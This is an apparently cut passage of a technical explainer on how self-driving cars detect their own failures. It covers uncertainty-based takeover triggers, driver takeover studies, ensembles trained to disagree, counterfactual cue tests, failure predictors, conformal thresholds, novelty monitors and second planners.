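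A court ruling may also keep other details of Tesla crashes secret. The Washington Post sued for the release of safety records on Tesla's cars. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge found that hardware and software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate would cause harm.

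## What a takeover trigger based on self-assessment can guarantee

The nine Tesla crashes show that a monitor can miss dangerous conditions, but not how much safer a monitor makes a car. That depends on how often the policy fails, how many of those failures set off an alarm in time, and how often the driver then takes over successfully.

A trigger based on the policy's own uncertainty needs few resources and no labelled failures. It also works relatively well in unfamiliar conditions, such as the rain and darkness in Grewal and colleagues' tests, and developers cannot list all such conditions in advance.

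However, setting the threshold from normal driving controls only the false-alarm rate. It cannot guarantee what share of failures will cross the threshold.

### How many failures remain

Suppose that a policy would fail $f$ times per million kilometres if nobody intervened, and that a share $c$ of these failures are confident. The trigger gives a timely alarm for a fraction $r$ of the rest, and after such an alarm the driver prevents the failure with probability $h$. The number of failures that remain per million kilometres is

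$$f\,\big[1 - (1-c)\,r\,h\big]$$

With illustrative rather than measured values of $f = 10$, $c = 0.3$, $r = 0.95$ and $h = 0.8$, three of the ten failures are confident. The trigger gives timely warning of 6.65 of the other seven, and the driver prevents 5.32 of those, so 4.68 of the ten failures remain. Even if every alarm came in time and every driver succeeded ($r = h = 1$), the three confident failures would remain.

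| Change to the example | Failures left per million km |
|---|---|
| None | 4.68 |
| Timely alarm for all non-confident failures ($r = 1$) | 4.40 |
| Driver always succeeds after an alarm ($h = 1$) | 3.35 |
| Half as many confident failures ($c = 0.15$) | 3.54 |
| $r = 1$ and $h = 1$ | 3.00 |

With these inputs, perfecting the trigger on the failures it can already detect prevents only 0.28 failures, while halving the confident share prevents 1.14.

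### What a lower threshold costs

How much a lower threshold helps depends on the uncertainty scores during confident failures. In the worst case, these scores have the same distribution as in safe driving, so any threshold flags equal shares of confident failures and safe windows.

At an average of 50 km/h, a million kilometres takes 20,000 hours, or 72 million one-second windows. If one window before each failure is early enough to be useful, the worst case looks like this:

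| Safe windows that set off an alarm | False alarms per million km | Expected warnings for the 3 confident failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 72,000 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 720,000 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 7.2 million | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 36 million | 1.5 |

If uncertainty scores are distributed the same way in confident failures as in safe driving, an alarm that warns of half these failures will also sound during half of all safe driving, which leaves the driver with little benefit from the automation. The trade-off improves if scores are somewhat higher in the failures, but it stays poor as long as the two distributions mostly overlap.

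Even the first row is impractical, because a false-alarm rate of one window in a thousand produces 72,000 false alarms for fewer than seven useful warnings. Keeping false alarms from outnumbering real ones gets harder as a policy fails less often, so simulator studies, whose policies fail often, can hide this problem. For a policy that fails ten times in a million kilometres, limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 km would require a threshold that only one safe window in 72,000 exceeds. A threshold that high would miss more failures, so $c$ would rise.

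False alarms can also lower $h$, because drivers may stop responding. In the first row of the table, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment in which an in-car assistant issued takeover requests. When the assistant gave explanations only on request, drivers complied less often if 67% of its information was accurate than if all of it was. Accuracy made no difference to compliance when the assistant explained what was happening and why without being asked.

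### How long drivers need

The value of $h$ depends heavily on how early the alarm comes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on conditionally automated driving, in which drivers may read or watch videos but must take over on request. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Takeover times usually have a distribution with a long upper tail, so an alarm timed for the average driver comes too late for a substantial minority.

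An alarm three seconds before a failure would leave the average driver about 0.3 seconds after that first input. An earlier alarm would give more time but is harder to provide, as the falling recall of Grewal and colleagues' ensemble showed. Designers therefore cannot choose $r$ and $h$ independently. Liang and colleagues also report that more time improves takeovers only up to a point, and that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

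Some cars give the driver far less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The takeover requests came about half a second before the cars left their lanes.

The danger continues after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied recordings of ordinary drivers supervising cars that steered and controlled their own speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time-to-collision (the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about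 a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. An experiment that counts a takeover as successful once the driver touches the brake may therefore overestimate $h$.

### Drivers who stop watching

The formula so far assumes that drivers never act without an alarm, but a driver who is watching the road can also prevent a confident failure. Human-factors researchers study such failures as silent failures, which Hussain, Large and Harvey define as failures in which the system cannot operate but does not detect its reduced capacity, so it does not request help.

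Drivers sometimes catch such failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the system's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. Some of these drivers probably reacted to a vehicle that the system had overlooked. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers failed to react.

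Takeover success rates vary widely between experiments. In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an automated car in a simulator, where it failed without warning at hazards such as roadworks and pedestrians. The drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded failures, or 85%. They had practised on one such failure beforehand, and three quarters of them had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. A takeover counted as a success if the driver steered or braked before the collision. Drivers did so 1.1 seconds before it on average, so some of these takeovers might still have ended in a crash. Success was less likely at night and when the hazard was initially hidden.

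DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports a much worse result from a test track. The 49 participants were allowed to read or write emails and believed the car was driving itself, though a safety driver was controlling it with a joystick. When the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning, none of them took over safely in time. Six recovered a little late, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. When the car did ask them to take over, they took 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel.

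To include these interventions in the model, let $u$ be the probability that the driver prevents a failure that comes without a timely alarm, and let $a = (1-c)\,r$ be the share of failures that come with one. The number left is then

$$f\,\big[a\,(1-h) + (1-a)(1-u)\big]$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.665. Suppose that drivers with no trigger watch the road carefully and prevent 60% of all failures, so that four remain per million kilometres:

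| | $u$ | Failures left per million km |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.6 | 4.00 |
| Trigger, drivers equally watchful | 0.6 | 2.67 |
| Trigger, drivers less watchful | 0.2 | 4.01 |

If drivers come to rely on the alarm and prevent only 20% of the failures that occur without one, the trigger's benefit disappears. Drivers then prevent 0.6 of the three confident failures instead of 1.8, so the number that end badly doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. A mostly reliable trigger might encourage this reliance, because drivers would learn that the car usually warns them.

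*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether it does. In a simulator, 45 people each supervised an automated car on five 25-minute city drives. For 22 people, the car handled everything on its own, while for the other 23 it reached a known limit five times per drive and issued a takeover request four seconds beforehand. Near the end of the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without slowing or giving a warning.

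| | No earlier requests | Five requests per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after the car had passed the speed limit sign before the barrier | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had received requests reacted significantly faster. This favours triggers, since visible requests seem to remind people that the car has limits. But five requests in 25 minutes is far more than a good policy would need. As the policy improves and requests become rare, drivers' experience will be more like that of the group that received none. The comparison is also imperfect, because Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, and the group that received requests trusted the system less even before its first drive.

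The effect of an occasional reminder may not last long. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in a simulator while free to watch videos. When the car swerved into the next lane, they watched the road more, but only until the swerving ended, and their trust later recovered fully. DEKRA found a somewhat longer effect. In the ten-minute period it analysed, participants who had received a false alarm spent about 44% of the time watching the road and the controls, up from 35%.

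None of these experiments compared the same car with and without an uncertainty-based trigger, so the fall in $u$ from 0.6 to 0.2 is hypothetical. To test for it, researchers would have to let people use such a trigger for weeks and then stage a failure that does not set it off.

### Agents that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

Some theoretical work proves safety guarantees for learners that ask for help when they are uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) analyse an imitator that can hand any decision to the demonstrator it is copying. Their proof does not need the assumption, made in earlier proofs, that the learner can restart after mistakes, which they compare to a driver getting a new car after every crash.

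The imitator starts with a list of possible policies that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each a weight for how plausible it is. At each step it does the following:

1. Update the weights using the demonstrator's actions so far. Policies that predicted those actions well gain weight.
2. Keep a set of top policies. A policy belongs to it if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses.
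3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any top policy gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

The probability of asking is therefore

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi} \pi(a \mid x)$$

where $x$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ now stands for an action, and the minimum is over the top policies.

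In the example of the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, suppose the list contains a causal policy, which brakes for pedestrians, and a confused policy, which brakes when the light is on. Each follows its own rule with probability 0.99. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is already on, both policies brake with probability 0.99. The lowest probabilities are 0.99 for braking and 0.01 for not braking, which add up to 1, so the imitator never asks and brakes with probability 0.99. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, the causal policy brakes with probability 0.99 and the confused policy with probability 0.01. The lowest probabilities are then 0.01 for braking and 0.01 for not braking, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.98.

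If the two policies start with equal weights, one "brake" answer makes the causal policy 99 times as plausible as the confused one, and a second makes it 9,801 times as plausible. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the confused policy drops out of the top set after the second answer, and the imitator then brakes on its own.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less often over time and that its behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. They also bound the probability that the imitator causes an event, such as a crash, that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. These results hold as long as the demonstrator's true policy stays in the top set, which happens with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true policy's initial weight.

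The guaranteed numbers are weak. For $|A|$ possible actions, the limit on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the true policy stays in the set with at least 99% probability, but the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. A car that makes ten decisions per second could ask for help with every decision for 15 million years without exceeding it. The method did much better in a small test, where an imitator with about half a million candidate policies recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients. It asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and in 20 runs it never lost a client.

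*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result for an agent that tries to maximise reward instead of copying a person. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most plausible, until they make up a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan's worst case has zero value, or if the mentor seems likely to earn considerably more reward.

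The central guarantee concerns events that have never happened, such as hitting a pedestrian. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero. This model fits past experience as well as the truth does, so no amount of safe driving can rule it out. If $\beta$ is high enough that the agent keeps this model, the agent will avoid the event or leave the decision to its mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the model's initial weight. With $w_E = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.99999$, that is 1%. The agent also eventually gets at least about as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

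Both proofs assume that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. The imitator's hypotheses must include the demonstrator's policy, while the pessimistic agent's must include the real environment and the mentor's policy, and its models must be rich enough to recognise the event. Cohen and colleagues concede that including the truth is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model never matches a person exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also be computed in practice only with very simple sets of models.

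The theorems also make optimistic assumptions about the human. When the learner queries the mentor, the mentor chooses the action in the same time step, which is like setting $h = 1$ and the takeover time to zero. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to respond cannot act that quickly when a pedestrian has just stepped into the road.

### What an ensemble leaves out

A car with a deep ensemble appears to follow the same principle, since it also asks for help when its models disagree. But the ideal learner keeps both the causal and the confused policy for as long as the data fit both. An ensemble contains only the policies that its training runs happened to produce, and if its members differ only in their random starts, they may all be confused. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, Cohen and colleagues' rule gives very different results:

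| Policies considered | Lowest probability of braking | Lowest probability of not braking | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One causal, one confused | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Five confused copies | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0% |

The guarantee fails here even if the network could represent the right policy. Some setting of its parameters may well make it brake for pedestrians, but the theorem requires that policy to be on the list with a positive weight, and if no training run finds it, its weight is in effect zero. A larger network does not solve this unless training also becomes more likely to find the causal policy.

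More training runs might help. If each run independently has a 20% chance of producing a causal policy, the probability that every network is confused is 33% with five networks and almost zero with fifty. If the chance is 2%, those probabilities are 90% and 36%. If simplicity bias or a shared loss function pushes every run towards relying on the light, the chance may be close to zero, and fifty networks would be little better than five.

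Even one causal member may not be enough to trigger a takeover, because its disagreement adds little to the variance of a large ensemble. Suppose each member outputs 1 for full braking and 0 for none. If one of five members brakes, the standard deviation is 0.4, but if one of fifty brakes, it is only 0.14, which may be below the threshold. Under the imitator's rule, one policy that disagrees is enough to make the imitator ask, provided that the policy has enough weight to belong to the top set.

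The ideal learner also makes better use of the rare frames that Spencer and colleagues pointed out, in which the expert has started to brake but the light is not yet on. In the example, each such frame multiplies the odds of the causal policy over the confused one by 99, so a few frames would be enough to tell which is right without asking the driver. Ordinary training gives these frames very little weight.

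The ideal learner can also favour simple rules. One natural choice is to halve a policy's initial weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If recognising a pedestrian takes 20 more bits than reading a light, the causal policy starts with about a millionth of the confused policy's weight. The designer can still keep it in the top set by making $\alpha$ smaller than that, but the learner will then ask more questions. An ordinary ensemble has no such setting. Lowering its alarm threshold makes the car more sensitive to disagreement among the policies it has, but cannot add a policy that training never produced.

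## Checks that do not depend on the policy's own uncertainty

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, so detecting one requires a check that was trained differently or uses different information. In the residual-risk model, such a check would turn some confident failures into failures with a warning.

The number of confident failures a check catches depends on how well it works in the scenes where the policy fails. Suppose the policy fails in one scene in 1,000, and the check misses one dangerous scene in 100. If these failures are independent, both fail in one scene in 100,000. But if the check misses half of the scenes where the policy fails, because the same conditions make those scenes hard for both, then both fail in one scene in 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

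A check built separately from the driving policy can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together, and ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some programmers had made the same mistakes, apparently because parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

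### Ensembles trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a way to make networks learn different cues from the same data. In their example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network can get every label right by looking at either the animal or the ground. Their method, DivDis, also needs unlabelled pictures in which this link is broken, such as cows on sand:

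1. Train one network with two or more outputs, called heads, and make each head fit the labelled pictures.
2. On the unlabelled pictures, penalise the heads when one head's answer helps to predict another's.
3. Keep each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head can avoid the penalty by always answering "cow".
4. Obtain labels for a few pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

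In symbols, training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{mix}}(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is head $i$, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The method aims for unrelated answers instead of opposite ones because a head that always contradicted another would still be using the same cue.

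Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with waterbirds always in front of water in the training set and landbirds always in front of land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8% right. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so apparently neither network had learned to rely on the bird. DivDis reached 82.4%. This is good evidence that ordinary ensembles can share a shortcut and that a different training method can prevent this, at least in image classification.

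A car could keep all the heads and raise an alarm when they disagree about the live image. Their disagreement might reveal a shortcut or causal confusion that members of an ordinary ensemble would share. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports better uncertainty estimates from a related method, D-BAT, which trains networks one after another to disagree with the earlier ones on unlabelled images. Neither method's published tests involved driving.

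Whether this works depends largely on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of unlabelled images in which the false cue still gave the right answer. DivDis did best when that share was a half, and D-BAT when it was zero. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. If the cue always holds, neither method can do better than chance. Training more than two networks brought no meaningful improvement.

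Ordinary road footage would be a poor test for the car that does not restart, because staying stopped is correct in nearly every frame where the car is stationary. Developers would have to pick out frames in which the light has just changed, which requires already suspecting that the policy relies on the cue.

Another option is to generate images that mix the cues in new ways, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) does. Some of its networks stopped using the main shortcut but relied more on another single feature. Greater disagreement between the networks also came with lower accuracy on familiar data, which would probably mean more false alarms in a car. De Haan and colleagues' method of hiding inputs produces disagreement more directly, but only between cues that developers can separate.

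### Changing one cue and watching the plan

Developers can also change a cue they suspect the policy relies on and compare the plans before and after, as Li and colleagues did with VAD's speed reading. The policy fails the test if its plan changes when it should not or fails to change when it should. Because this test compares the plan with what the scene requires, it can expose causal confusion or a shortcut even if every ensemble member has it.

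In a simulator, a scene can be changed exactly. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from CARLA scenes and measures how the driving of PlanT 2.0 changes. This shows how much each object matters to the policy, and the paper uses the results to judge indirect measures based on the network's attention.

Real camera images are harder to edit. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used an image-editing network that also removes an object's shadow and reflections, because these could still give the object away. They scaled each change in the plan by the change that blank camera images cause:

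$$r = \frac{D(\text{plan without the object},\ \text{original plan})}{D(\text{plan with blank images},\ \text{original plan})}$$

where $D$ is the distance between two trajectories. If removing a pedestrian moved a plan by 0.1 metres and blanking the cameras moved it by 2 metres, $r$ would be 5%. That would be worrying if the pedestrian was crossing, but correct if the pedestrian was standing well back from the road.

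A test that alters a scene needs a reference for how the plan should change. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) supplies reference trajectories for altered scenes and checks that they avoid collisions and stay on the road. The paper describes these trajectories as physically consistent references, since the altered scenes never happened and could not be recorded.

Some driving models write a reason before they plan, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian". Developers can check whether that reason is sensible, but a sensible reason is weak evidence that the plan depends on it. Manalu and colleagues replaced the reasons in four models with contradictory ones and compared the effect with that of paraphrasing them. Contradicting the reason altered the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did.

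The test misses any cue that nobody thinks to change. The image tests, for example, removed only objects that the models mentioned in their written reasons. Removing every object in turn avoids this problem but requires a complete list of objects, which is available in a simulator but not on the road.

Most of this work has to happen before a car is released, but some inputs are easy to change while driving. While the car waits at a traffic light, software could run the policy a second time with a false speed reading of 10 km/h. If the decision changes from waiting to driving, the policy may be responding to its own speed rather than to the light. An alarm based on this change would also sound at red lights, where waiting is correct, so the check would be more useful for testing a policy than for warning a driver.

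### Predictors trained on recorded failures

A failure predictor is a network that learns from examples of a policy's mistakes and estimates whether the policy is about to make another. It can raise an alarm even when the policy is certain, if the predictor's training data includes similar mistakes.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a predictor to detect whether a driving model would fail within the next two seconds, using recent camera images, speeds and steering angles. They counted a failure when the model's speed or steering differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. They divided about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland into three parts, one to train the driving model, one to collect its mistakes for the predictor, and one for testing. They collected the mistakes on separate data because a model's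 errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

When the predictor was used to decide when a human should drive, it prevented more failures than MC dropout did for the same amount of human driving. However, the driving model did not have the route, so it often "failed" at junctions, where it could not tell which way the driver would turn. The predictor could have learned to anticipate these failures by recognising junctions, without learning anything about dangerous plans.

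Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predict collisions specifically. Their monitor reads the planner's internal representations of the plan and of other road users. During training, it learns whether the planned path would overlap with where those road users actually went. An early version, CATPlan, improved average precision by a relative 54.8% over a baseline that compared the plan with the planner's own forecasts of traffic. (Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds. A relative gain of 54.8% would raise it from 40% to 62%, for instance.)

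The current version, RiskMonitor, also receives the distances between the plan and the forecast paths. It distinguished colliding plans from safe ones better than a deep ensemble did on all four planners tested. In a simulator with deliberately dangerous scenarios, braking to a standstill when it raised an alarm cut the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%.

About half of the simulated samples in those scenarios involved a collision, which inflates the monitor's precision. When the threshold was set to catch half of the collisions, 95% of alarms were correct. On recordings of ordinary drives, where collisions are much rarer, precision at the same recall was 47% to 63%.

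Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a much simpler monitor on failures from closed-loop drives in Bench2Drive. For each internal representation of a road user, the car itself or part of the map, the monitor computes a weighted sum, then combines these sums so that a few high values can dominate. They set the threshold to give false alarms in at most 5% of safe frames:

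| Policy | Failures with an alarm in the last 2 seconds | The same, for a check on sudden changes in the plan | Average warning time, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 51% | 0.7 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 57% | 1.1 s |
| VAD | 71% | 72% | 1.2 s |

The monitor was clearly better at telling individual frames apart, but on two of the three policies it warned of no more failures than the check on sudden changes. The warnings also come too late for most drivers, though automatic braking could use them. A false-alarm rate of 5% of frames amounts to three seconds of false alarms in every minute of safe driving.

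The labels covered collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. A car that stayed stopped at a green light would not count as a failure, so the labels did not train the monitor to detect that kind of causal confusion. More generally, a predictor can catch any of the four sources of confident failure, but only if its training records contain enough examples.

The predictor may also learn its own shortcut. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to recognise when VAD's plan would differ from the human driver's or cause a collision. A monitor given only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.844 for one given VAD's internal planning features. Combining the two did not help.

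Some of this success came from recognising difficult manoeuvres. The navigation command alone predicted errors in the car's final direction with an AUC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the AUC was only about 0.70 whichever inputs the monitor had. All of these tests were open loop.

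A monitor that reads the policy's internal features also depends on the policy's perception, so it may miss a pedestrian that the image network missed.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

With recorded failures, developers can also set a threshold that limits the share of failures an alarm misses, which a threshold based on normal driving cannot do. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for this:

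1. Collect $n$ failures that played no part in training the monitor, and note the highest score in the seconds before each.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down.
4. Raise the alarm when a score reaches the threshold.

The guarantee is then

$$P(\text{the next failure is missed}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

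With 99 recorded failures and a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The next failure is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 5%. The scores need not be accurate or follow any particular distribution.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the recorded failures and the next one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. This assumption can fail when the policy is used in a new city, the season changes, the policy is updated, or an attacker adapts to the monitor.

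Even with exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over all failures. Suppose that 2% of failures are cars stuck at green lights, and that the monitor misses every one. If it misses 3% of the others, its overall miss rate is still just under 5%, so the guarantee holds even though drivers stuck at green lights get no warning. The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If the fifth-lowest score is typical of safe driving, the alarm will sound almost constantly.

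### Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes

A novelty monitor can be trained without recorded failures. It learns what the training data look like and raises an alarm when the current input is different. SelfOracle, which Grewal and colleagues compared with their ensembles, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs images poorly when they differ from its training images, so a large reconstruction error signals an unfamiliar scene.

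SelfOracle has no access to the driving network and shares only its training images. However, a scene that is common in those images, such as a car waiting at a light that has just turned green, looks familiar to SelfOracle whether or not the policy handles it correctly. This may be why SelfOracle missed many of the failures that faulty networks caused in sunny weather.

Advani and colleagues found an even weaker result on VAD. They measured how much its camera features and its internal overhead view of the scene differed from the training data. These measures predicted flawed plans about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.500 and 0.526. Similar measures reached 0.64 to 0.73 on a different task, lane mapping, so novelty can be informative, depending on whether the model's mistakes happen in unusual scenes.

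Of the four sources of confident failure, an adversarial patch seems the most likely to look unusual, but a small patch or one that resembles a road repair may barely change the novelty score of the whole image. Novelty monitors are better suited to rain, snow and unfamiliar places, though they will raise a false alarm when an unusual scene is harmless.

### A second planner

A rule-based planner is not trained on an expert's recordings, so it cannot pick up causal confusion from them. It could run alongside the learned policy and raise an alarm when the two plans differ or when its rules predict a collision.

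*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares 16 classical planners with the learned planner in UniAD. Each classical planner combines a method for finding a path, such as a grid search, with a method for choosing the speed and small deviations from that path. All 16 used UniAD's detected road users, forecasts and drivable areas as input. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD.

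The difference was largest when another car was standing still. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best rule-based planner hit it in 13. In one scene, UniAD drove into a car 20 metres ahead that its own perception had detected. A second planner should catch this kind of failure, since the information needed to avoid the crash was available and the learned planner did not use it properly.

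Across all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The rule-based planner completed the route in 31 of these cases, but it too hit a car in 131. Look did not rerun these scenes with perfect perception, so it is unclear how many of the shared failures began with a missed or misplaced object. The rule-based planner brought no improvement where UniAD's forecasts were predictably wrong, such as when other cars suddenly steered towards the ego vehicle.

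These figures are for replacing the planner, not for using a second one as an alarm. An alarm based on disagreement could sound when both planners would crash, since their paths may still differ. It could also sound when both are safe, for example if one passes a parked car and the other waits behind it. A simpler check would keep the learned plan and test whether it overlaps with the forecast paths of other road users. Xiong and colleagues found such a rule precise when it predicted an overlap, but errors in the forecasts made it uninformative for most other plans.

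The rules can also leave out something important. The planners in Look's comparison received no information about traffic lights, so they could not be used to decide whether a driver should restart at one. A patch that hides a vehicle from UniAD's perception hides it from both planners.

### Sensors of a different kind

Radar and LiDAR measure the distance to an obstacle, which a painted pattern does not change. A separate emergency check could compare that distance with the distance the car needs to stop:

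$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres to stop. If the sensor detects an obstacle in the planned path at 25 metres and the plan includes no braking, the alarm should sound, regardless of the camera network's output.

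This could catch a patch that hides a vehicle, or an obstacle that every camera-based ensemble member has missed. It would not help the car at the green light, because neither sensor can detect the light's colour. It would also not catch a plan that follows the wrong lane when that lane is empty.

The check has to remain separate from the policy. When developers feed LiDAR into the same network as the cameras, the network may learn to give the LiDAR little weight. TransFuser++ had LiDAR and still drove into a wall with a photograph of a road on it. Hecker and colleagues suggested adding laser scanners and radar to their system but did not test whether these would improve its failure predictions.

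Different sensors can also fail in the same conditions. Thick fog and dust scatter the light that both LiDAR and cameras rely on. Radar works better in fog, but it also detects signs, bridges and parked cars. Software that filters out stationary objects to avoid false alarms may also filter out a stopped vehicle in the lane.

### People who intervene without a request

A supervising driver can take over whenever the car seems about to make a mistake. The driver sees the road directly and did not learn to drive from the policy's training data, so a driver can in principle catch confident failures from all four sources. This works only if the danger is visible early enough and the driver is watching, and drivers' success varied widely in the experiments on silent failures.

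Human-gated imitation learning uses these interventions to improve the policy. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues had a person supervise the policy and take control when it seemed to be entering an unsafe state. The person drove until the car was safe again, and those corrections were added to the training data. Ordinary DAgger can switch control back and forth between the person and the policy, which makes it harder for the person to drive naturally.

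The method also records how much an ensemble's members disagree at each intervention, and uses these values to set a threshold for later. Developers could use the same record to measure how often their uncertainty estimate fails. If the variance was below the threshold at 30 of 100 necessary interventions, at least 30 of the failures would have come without a timely alarm. But developers who set the threshold from these interventions would need new ones to test it.

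A record of driver interventions leaves out failures that the driver did not notice and includes unnecessary interventions by cautious drivers. A patch that moves the car out of its lane in less than a second will rarely appear in the record as a successful intervention. Drivers can also share the policy's mistake, for instance if both overlook a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun, or if the driver has come to trust the car after a long period of good driving.

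### The seven checks compared

| Check | What raises the alarm | Confident failures it could catch | What researchers have measured | When it fails along with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained to disagree | Members give different plans | Causal confusion and shortcuts that ordinary copies would share | 82% accuracy on the hardest bird photographs, against 35% for an ordinary pair; no driving tests | The false cue also works in the unlabelled data |
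| Changing one cue | The plan changes too much or too little | Causal confusion and shortcuts, even if every member has them | In four models, changing the written reason had little effect on the plan | Nobody thinks to change the cue |
| Failure predictor | High predicted risk | Any kind that is common in the recorded failures | Warnings before 50% to 73% of failures, with false alarms in up to 5% of safe frames | The records lack that kind of failure, or the policy's features omit the hazard |
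| Novelty monitor | The input is unlike the training data | Some conspicuous patches | AUC of 0.50 to 0.53 for flawed plans by VAD | The scene looks familiar |
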